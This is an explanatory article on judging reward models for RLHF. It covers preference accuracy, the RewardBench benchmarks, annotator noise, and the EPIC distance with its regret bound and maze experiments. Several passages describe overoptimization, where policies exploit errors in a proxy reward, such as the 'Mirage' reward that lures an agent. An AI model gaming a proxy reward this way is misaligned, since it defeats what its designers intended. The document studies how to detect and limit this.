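# Evaluating reward models by the behavior of the policies trained on them

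## What is a learned reward, and in what ways can it be scored?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behavior. Developers train one for objectives that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness in conversation, and then train the system to earn high scores from it. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make ChatGPT a success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, post-training, which also rewards models directly for answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics. Where no such check exists, the learned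 score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

Researchers have three main ways of judging a reward model. They can count how often it agrees with human choices held out of training, measure how much it differs from the true reward, or optimize a policy for it and measure how much true reward is lost. These measures can rank the same reward models differently.

### States, actions and returns

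In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state (a position on a chessboard, say), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and it may be a fixed choice for each state or a set of probabilities. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard formulation. The return of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

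return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The expected return, J(π), is the average return of a policy π over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment. Training searches for a policy with a high J.

J depends on which reward is used to compute it. The same policy has one J under the reward model it was trained to maximize and another under the true reward, which is the score the designers care about. The gap between the two is central to evaluating reward models by the policies trained on them.

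Language models fit this scheme in a simplified form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. A run then has a single step, so discounting has no effect, and J is the average reward over prompts and the policy's responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, instead treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. Each action appends a token, so the transitions are known and only the reward is missing. In this version, a discount factor below 1 favors shorter responses. Most work on scoring reward models for language models uses the one-step description, while the work on reward distances grew out of problems with many steps.

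### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one or grade a single response on a scale, so reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference, not its strength.

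To get from such labels to scores, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model is commonly a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

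The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and they do not always choose that way. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several variants, including one in which annotators' choices follow the formula 90% of the time and are otherwise random.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons cannot determine a score's absolute level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for language models, shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalized objective described below. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

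Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that developers fit the reward model to compare pairs correctly, but then use it to train a policy. A function that compares pairs well may still be a poor one for training a policy.

### How a policy uses the score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model's parameters do not change, and only the ranking of the n responses matters.

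Even so, the system behaves differently from the model it started with, and researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often writes things that the old one would almost never have written. For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n = 1,000 and about 10 when n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats because best-of-n can pick only among responses the original model already produces.

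Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, while limiting how far the policy can move in any one update. Developers usually add a penalty for distance from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

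where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Unlike best-of-n, PPO responds to the size of the scores as well as to their order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalized objective has a known solution: the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy:

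r = β log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference data. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. A developer who already has a reward model can still use it to decide which of two responses counts as preferred. The policy then learns only which response scored higher, not by how much.

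All three methods push the policy toward whatever the data or the reward model favors, mistakes included. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a policy that maximizes a proxy reward within a KL budget K, where the proxy is fitted to M comparisons and the true reward is unobserved. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Optimizing beyond what the comparisons can support brings no further gain and can do harm. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward so that they could measure it. They found that the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued, which they call overoptimization.

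### Three scores for a reward model

*Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. The measure needs only a set of labeled pairs and one pass of the reward model over them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the standard practice for language models. It ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. It also tests the reward model only on the kinds of responses in the test set, and a policy that trains on the reward model will start to produce other kinds.

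A *reward distance* compares the learned reward with the true one directly, as two functions. Subtracting one from the other and measuring the size of the result does not work, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows with two counterexamples. A reward multiplied by a hundred still ranks all policies in the same order, yet the numerical difference from the original is large. A very small reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, yet the numerical difference is small. A useful distance has to ignore differences that do not affect behavior. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), does so without a model of the environment. The STARC distances use the environment's dynamics to bound worst-case regret from above and below.

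*Policy regret* is the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward. If π is the policy that results from optimizing the proxy, the normalized form is

regret = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

with every J computed under the true reward. The maximum and minimum run over all available policies. A regret of 0 means that the proxy cost nothing, and a regret of 1 means that optimizing it produced the worst policy possible. The division removes the units: doubling every true reward, or adding a constant to J for every policy, leaves the fraction unchanged. (If all policies are equally good, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to lose.) It also makes the number depend on how bad the worst policy is. Where some available policy would be catastrophic, a regret of 0.01 can still be a serious loss. Small artificial problems allow an exact calculation of both extremes.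 For a language model nobody can find the best or the worst policy, and researchers have to use estimates.

Two reward models can be equally accurate but differ in regret, as an example from Gleave and colleagues shows. An agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose the true rewards are 10, 6 and 0. One reward model has learned the order A, C, B, and another has learned B, A, C. Both have the same accuracy, since each ranks two of the three pairs correctly. An agent that optimizes the first goes to A, with a regret of 0. An agent that optimizes the second goes to B, with a regret of (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4. Now suppose state A becomes unreachable after training. The first agent goes to C, the worse of the two remaining states, and its regret rises to 1. The second still goes to B, which now has a regret of 0. Regret therefore depends on the environment as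 well as the reward model, so low regret in one environment does not guarantee low regret in another.

### What each score requires

Regret comes closest to what developers want to know. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) calls the performance of the resulting language model the "ultimate test" of a reward model, but explains that few people run this test because training and evaluating a language model for each reward model is prohibitively expensive. The result is also hard to interpret. Gleave and colleagues note that a policy may do badly because the reward model is wrong or because the optimizer failed, and you can't tell which from the outcome alone. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such results are sensitive to the choice of algorithm and to randomness in the environment.

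The trained policy also needs to be judged, usually by human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that failures in training and evaluation will therefore be correlated. Annotators who reward confident errors when labeling the pairs will probably reward them again when grading the trained policy.

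Reward distances can be computed without training a policy, but they require a true reward to compare with, and people generally use reward modeling because they don't have one. Gleave and colleagues accept that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest that benchmark builders fit one reward model to a large human dataset and treat it as the true reward when judging models trained on less data, which requires trusting that the first model is accurate.

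The remaining option is accuracy, which is easy to measure and needs neither a trained policy nor a true reward. Its usefulness depends on whether it predicts how well a policy optimized against the reward model will perform. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark, explicitly states that a good benchmark should forecast performance in use so that researchers can avoid running the full experiment. Early evidence was discouraging. In a synthetic setting, Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the optimized policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

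## What does held-out preference accuracy measure, and what does it miss?

Each item in a test of preference accuracy has a prompt, one preferred response and one or more rejected responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write the definition so that it covers any number of rejected responses:

accuracy = (items where the preferred response outscores every rejected one) / (all items)

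Random scores give 25% when each item has three rejected responses, compared with 50% for pairs.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before 2024, developers usually tested a reward model on held-out data from earlier RLHF projects. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark made for testing reward models. Its four main sections contain 2,985 items, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Most of the prompts come from existing evaluations, and the team looked for pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one response. The Reasoning section, for example, pairs correct code with buggy code that often differs by only one or two tokens. Chat Hard includes responses that read well but answer a slightly different question. The Safety section mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless requests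 that contain alarming words.

The final RewardBench score averages the accuracy in each section. A fifth section, made up of older human preference test sets, counts half as much as the others, partly because its labels are noisy.

By 2025 the leading reward models scored so high on RewardBench that the same group built a harder successor. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unreleased questions from real users. This matters because many benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that later grade the trained policy, so the two results may agree only because they share prompts. Most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models. The way the team separated right responses from wrong ones varies by domain:

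| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge accuracy independently and must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A rubric for when to comply and when to refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
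| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, such as the colors of the rainbow |

Outside its Ties subset, RewardBench 2 gives each item one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the right response above all three, which is stricter than comparing it with a single wrong response. If each wrong response outscores the right one on 10% of items, the model fails 10% to 30% of items, depending on how much those failures overlap. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

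Ties is the only domain in which the size of a score gap counts. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Why both responses answer the same prompt

If a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, the differences between those scores stay the same. The offset therefore cannot change held-out preference accuracy, which response scores highest, or which one best-of-n sampling selects. A test that compared responses to different prompts would penalize reward models for such offsets, even though they affect none of these results.

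The same cancellation can also help in training. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting a reward model to numerical grades directly (the pointwise method) with fitting it to differences between grades for the same prompt (the pairwise method). Suppose annotators give two responses 8 and 9 on an easy prompt, and 2 and 3 on a hard one. The pairwise method fits a difference of 1 for each prompt, while the pointwise method also has to fit the six-point drop between prompts. If the reward model is too simple to represent that drop, trying to fit it may distort the model's ranking of responses. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the pointwise fit incurs regret with high probability, while the pairwise fit almost certainly incurs none once there are enough prompts.

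But differences discard information, so absolute grades are more informative when the prompts have no offsets and the data rarely include both a good and a bad response to the same prompt. In a simulation with these conditions, the pointwise method had lower regret, but the pairwise method overtook it as the researchers increased the offsets. They also tested both methods on language model responses to 1,000 prompts, with grades from three existing reward models. The pairwise method had clearly lower regret for all three once there were at least 64 graded responses per prompt, far more than most preference datasets contain. With 512, it reduced regret by 10% to 24%.

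Offsets do matter when responses to different prompts compete with each other, such as when a developer trains on only the highest-scoring part of a dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models each select 30% of the responses to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction left every within-prompt comparison, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0–4 scale. In a separate experiment, they trained one reward model to match each prompt's average rating and another to ignore it. The second was slightly more accurate (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower. A preliminary test found no difference in a language model trained on the selected data, so it is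 unclear how much these differences in selection affect the final policy.

### A reward model with 98% accuracy and a regret of 1

Even when all the responses answer the same prompt, accuracy can be a poor guide to regret. Suppose there are a hundred possible responses with true scores from 1 to 100, and the proxy ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one at the top.

The 100 responses form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. The proxy misorders only the 99 pairs that include the worst response, so its accuracy is 4,851 / 4,950, or 98%. A policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the worst response, and its normalized regret is (100 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 1, the highest possible value.

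Now suppose the proxy ranks everything correctly except that it puts the best response at the bottom. It again misorders 99 pairs, so its accuracy is still 98%. But the policy that maximizes it gives the second-best response, with a regret of (100 − 99) / 99, or about 0.01. Regret can also be low when accuracy is low. If a proxy puts the best response on top and reverses the order of all the others, its accuracy is 2%, but the policy that maximizes it has a regret of 0.

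Best-of-n sampling optimizes less aggressively. If the starting policy samples uniformly with replacement from the hundred responses, a sample of n includes the worst response with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the first proxy selects that response whenever it is included.

| n | Chance that the sample includes the worst response | Average true score, selecting by the proxy | Average true score, selecting by the true reward |
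|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 82.8 | 91.4 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 80.8 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 37.0 | 99.4 |

The proxy's accuracy is 98% at every n. At n = 4 it is nearly as good as the true reward, but its results peak at around n = 10 and are worse than a random choice by n = 100. Gao and colleagues call this rise and fall overoptimization, and here a single misplaced response is enough to cause it.

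Larger groups of responses make the error only slightly easier to detect. If each test item had four different responses drawn at random from the hundred, the proxy would fail whenever the four included the worst of the hundred, and its accuracy would be 96%. A small test could also miss the error entirely, because a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing no misordered pairs.

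### Errors that count equally but matter unequally

Accuracy treats all misrankings alike. Shang and colleagues instead sort errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the average score of the policy's responses, because training moves the policy away from such responses. The exception is when the response is in fact the best one. A wrong score also has little effect if the starting policy almost never gives that response. In the hundred-response example, if the policy gave the worst response once in a million draws, best-of-n would need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of encountering it. But their proof requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs, so this protection weakens with longer training.

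Some errors even help training. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that it already gives often, and a proxy that scores this response too low can push the policy toward better ones.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to derive a modified accuracy, which does not count a misranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still unreliable, since its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

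Accuracy does not depend on the size of score gaps, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, although small gaps can slow training. It also weights all errors equally, so ranking a nearly perfect response above a perfect one lowers accuracy as much as ranking a terrible response above the perfect one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models assign about the same score gaps to pairs that divide annotators as to pairs on which annotators agree, even when the training data include every annotator's label. A test with one label per pair cannot reveal this overconfidence.

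Held-out accuracy is also measured on responses fixed in advance, while the policy's responses change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound on a reward model's error when new comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data. The bound no longer applies once the policy has moved away from that distribution, and held-out accuracy has the same limitation. To correct for this shift, the paper reweights the training comparisons toward responses that the current policy is likely to give, and it proves a separate bound for this method.

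### Noise in the labels

People often disagree about which response is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the annotators who labeled the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. The rate depends on the task. For the benchmark *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports rates from about 65% to 85%. The lowest rates came from the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from a single trained policy. Labels may be least reliable for responses like these, which matter most after training.

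People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response as before 68% of the time.

Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy any reward model can reach. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two random annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's choice, matches a random annotator with probability q. If all pairs are equally contested, an agreement rate of 73% implies that q is about 0.84, so the highest attainable accuracy is about 84%. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the highest attainable accuracy is 73%. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older test sets lower, at 60% to 70%. Near such a ceiling, a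 higher score may only mean a better fit to the habits of particular annotators.

Asking several people helps. In the summarization study, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mostly avoid the problem by using pairs with a checkable difference, but this introduces other errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models and flagged items where stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official label. It flagged 21% of the precise instruction following items in RewardBench 2 and 7% to 10% in the four other domains examined. Typically, the response labeled best passes a program's check but serves the user worse than a rejected one. Another language model judged that 81% of the flagged items across all the benchmarks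 in the audit were mislabeled or had no clear best answer.

The audit also found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest scorer in the RewardBench 2 paper, agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Land and Bikel think its developers may have trained it on data that overlap with the benchmark or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

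Some evidence supports the benchmarks' labels. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students relabeled 50 RewardBench items that the best models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time. This result may be compatible with the audit's findings, because almost half of RewardBench consists of code and math items, and the audit flagged fewer than 1% of those.

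### The case for accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires neither a trained policy nor the true reward, so researchers can test many reward models with little compute. *RewardBench 2* scored more than 100 reward models but ran PPO with only 17. The benchmark scores correlated closely with best-of-n results but only loosely with PPO results.

The results are repeatable, too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored seven reward models on the two benchmarks, and all twelve scores they compared were within one point of the published ones. Another model scored 4.8 points below its published result on RewardBench 2. Policy training results are much harder to reproduce this closely.

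Accuracy is most informative when broken down by subject. Lambert and colleagues found that the reward model UltraRM-13b preferred a helpful answer to a refusal on 95% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, but preferred the refusal on only 18% of dangerous requests. Together, these results show that the model favored compliance almost regardless of the request, which the 95% figure alone would hide. A developer could learn this without training a policy on the reward model.

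## How does EPIC compare two rewards without training a policy?

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for problems with many steps, where a reward R(s, a, s′) scores each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. EPIC rewrites the learned reward and the true reward in a standard form, which removes differences that don't affect the best behavior, and then measures how closely the results correlate.

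### Which rewards are equivalent

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by positive scaling and potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here λ is any positive number, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a potential function, which gives each state a score. Developers often add shaping terms to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal.

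Suppose an agent starts in room A, walks through room B to room C and stays there. The rooms have potentials of 0, 5 and 10, and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for the first move and 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 for the second, for a discounted total of 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.1. Every further step in room C adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −8.1, so the agent gains nothing overall from the shaping.

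The same cancellation happens on any path. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part shrinks to zero as the run continues, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes the expected return J of every policy by the same amount, and scaling multiplies every J by λ, so neither changes which policies are best. Adding a constant c to every reward is also a form of shaping, with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state.

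This argument does not depend on how the environment works, so equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding any term other than shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

If a language model gives one response and stops, there is no later state, so shaping only adds an offset to the reward that depends on the prompt. This offset cancels when we compare responses to the same prompt.

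### Removing the shaping

To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for random draws and E for the average over them. S and S′ are independent draws from one distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. If m is the average potential of a randomly drawn state, shaping contributes the following to each term:

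| Term | Meaning | Contribution of shaping |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | Reward for the transition itself | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | Average reward for leaving s′, discounted | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| − E[R(s, A, S′)] | Average reward for leaving s, subtracted | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S, A, S′)] | Average reward overall, discounted and subtracted | γm − γ²m |

The contributions add up to zero, whatever the potential. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical version.

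EPIC draws S′ without regard to s, so its averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a robot crossing a room in a single step. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately. Drawing S′ this way makes the canonical reward independent of the environment's dynamics, and a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment.

### Measuring the distance

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which specifies the situations to compare and how much weight each gets. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over these transitions and converts it into a distance:

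EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and perfectly opposed rewards 1. The square root stretches the lower end of the scale, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

Correlation doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant, but it changes sign when the reward is negated. A reward therefore has a distance of 0 from a rescaled copy of itself and 1 from its negative. Unlike preference accuracy, the distance depends on the size of reward differences.

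EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a learned reward to the true reward is at most its distance to a stand-in, such as a model fitted to a larger dataset, plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, using it to evaluate other reward models misstates their distances to the true reward by at most 0.05.

In a simple simulated task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies with PPO for the same comparisons would take over four hours.

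### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π be an optimal policy for the true reward R and π̂ an optimal policy for the learned reward. With finitely many states and actions, and with J computed under the true reward,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂(1 − γ)⁻¹ × EPIC distance

‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ is the sum of the discount weights, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

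K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions the two policies make. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at that step. If a policy makes a transition half the time at some step and the coverage distribution gives it a weight of 1%, K must be at least 50. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no value of K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

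The 16 is the product of three factors:

- A factor of 2 arises because the two rewards can disagree about the return of both policies.
- Another 2 converts the EPIC distance into an average difference between the rewards, after canonicalization and scaling to a common size.
- A factor of 4 covers the return to the original scale, since the canonical reward is a sum of four terms, each no larger than ‖R‖₂.

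The bound is loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 405 for a 3 × 3 grid with five actions. If the true reward has the same magnitude everywhere, the bound rules out nothing unless the distance is below 1/(8K), which is about 0.0003 for K = 405 and 0.125 even for K = 1. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it provides little information about regret at the distances learned rewards usually have.

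The bound also works in only one direction, because a large distance does not imply a large regret. Suppose an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on the state. Every policy then earns the same return, so every reward model has zero regret. No distance can bound regret from below in every environment, so the STARC distances use the dynamics of a specific one.

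### Tests in a grid and a maze

Gleave and colleagues first compared hand-written rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. Two of these rewards, Sparse and Dense, look different but have an EPIC distance of 0, because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse.

A second pair, Path and Cliff, has an EPIC distance of 0.27. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training a policy on each would show no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a safer route with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff where the penalty is 4. EPIC can detect this difference without a slippery grid because it compares the rewards directly.

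The EPIC paper also tests two simpler distances. One correlates the returns of whole episodes, and the other searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. In a task where an agent moves along a line, these put equivalent rewards 0.56 and 0.58 apart, while EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart. The return correlation failed because the starting state varied, and so did the leftover term −Φ(s₀). The search failed because its numerical optimization was inaccurate.

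The main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data: one by regression on the true reward's values, one from preferences, and two from demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, while the other also depended on the action. They added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to produce misleading distances. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved.

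They measured the distances under three coverage distributions, which came from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance × 1,000, random | Distance × 1,000, expert | Distance × 1,000, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
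| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on the two learned rewards closest to the true reward earned near-expert returns in both mazes. The AIRL rewards were roughly ten times farther from the true reward, and policies trained on them did badly in both mazes. Under the mixture, a distance of 0.894 implies a negative correlation with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues found that distance and regret tracked each other closely while the rewards were being learned.

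These results are good evidence that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but they come from four learned rewards in one kind of maze. They are weaker evidence that EPIC can rank good rewards. The regression reward was closer to the true reward than the preference reward under all three coverage distributions, yet when the wall moved, the policy trained on the preference reward got a higher return than those trained on the regression reward or even the true reward. Differences this small may therefore reflect how easily a policy learns from a reward as well as how accurate the reward is.

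AIRL trains a policy alongside each reward, and these policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed, probably because the rewards were accurate on the transitions the first policies made but not on those a new policy tries while learning.

### Mirage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward is at the goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A policy that maximizes Mirage should go there instead of to the goal, and the policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

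Under random coverage, Mirage's distance (× 1,000) was 17, less than half that of the best learned reward, so a developer choosing among the five rewards by this distance would have picked Mirage. The distance was low because an agent acting at random rarely gets past the wall, which left few transitions near the mirage state in the sample. Under expert coverage, the distance was 0.05, the same as the sampling error from comparing the true reward with itself, because the expert goes straight to the goal.

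Under the mixture, Mirage's distance rose to 397, about the same as that of the state-only AIRL reward, which also led to poor policies. The expert's actions often took the agent around the wall, and the random actions then led it away from the goal and sometimes to the mirage state.

Under random coverage, the confidence intervals did give some warning. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance ran from 3.5 to 35, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. A few rare transitions evidently had a large effect on Mirage's result. Under expert coverage there was no such warning, because Mirage's interval was about as narrow as the true reward's.

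This is consistent with the regret bound. The optimal policy for Mirage spends most of its time in a region with almost no weight under random or expert coverage, so K is very large and the bound allows a large regret. But K depends on where the optimized policies go, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance. Training a policy on the learned reward would reveal this, but EPIC was meant to avoid that step.

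Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box gives information only about the transitions it covers. This limit also applies to preference accuracy and to training a policy, which tests the reward only on the transitions that policy visits. The mixture of expert and random actions detected the flaw in Mirage because it happened to reach the relevant transitions, and it could have missed a mirage state that neither kind of action led to.

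They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Coverage that is too narrow can also make good rewards look bad. When they confined a random agent to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 705, above the 558 for the AIRL reward that depends on state and action.

### Recent results with EPIC

Researchers still use EPIC when they know the true reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) applies a simplified form of it to predictions of task progress. This form requires only the correlation because the reward depends only on the state. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image-scoring reward models brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Policies also learned faster from the fine-tuned models, which fits the PointMaze results.

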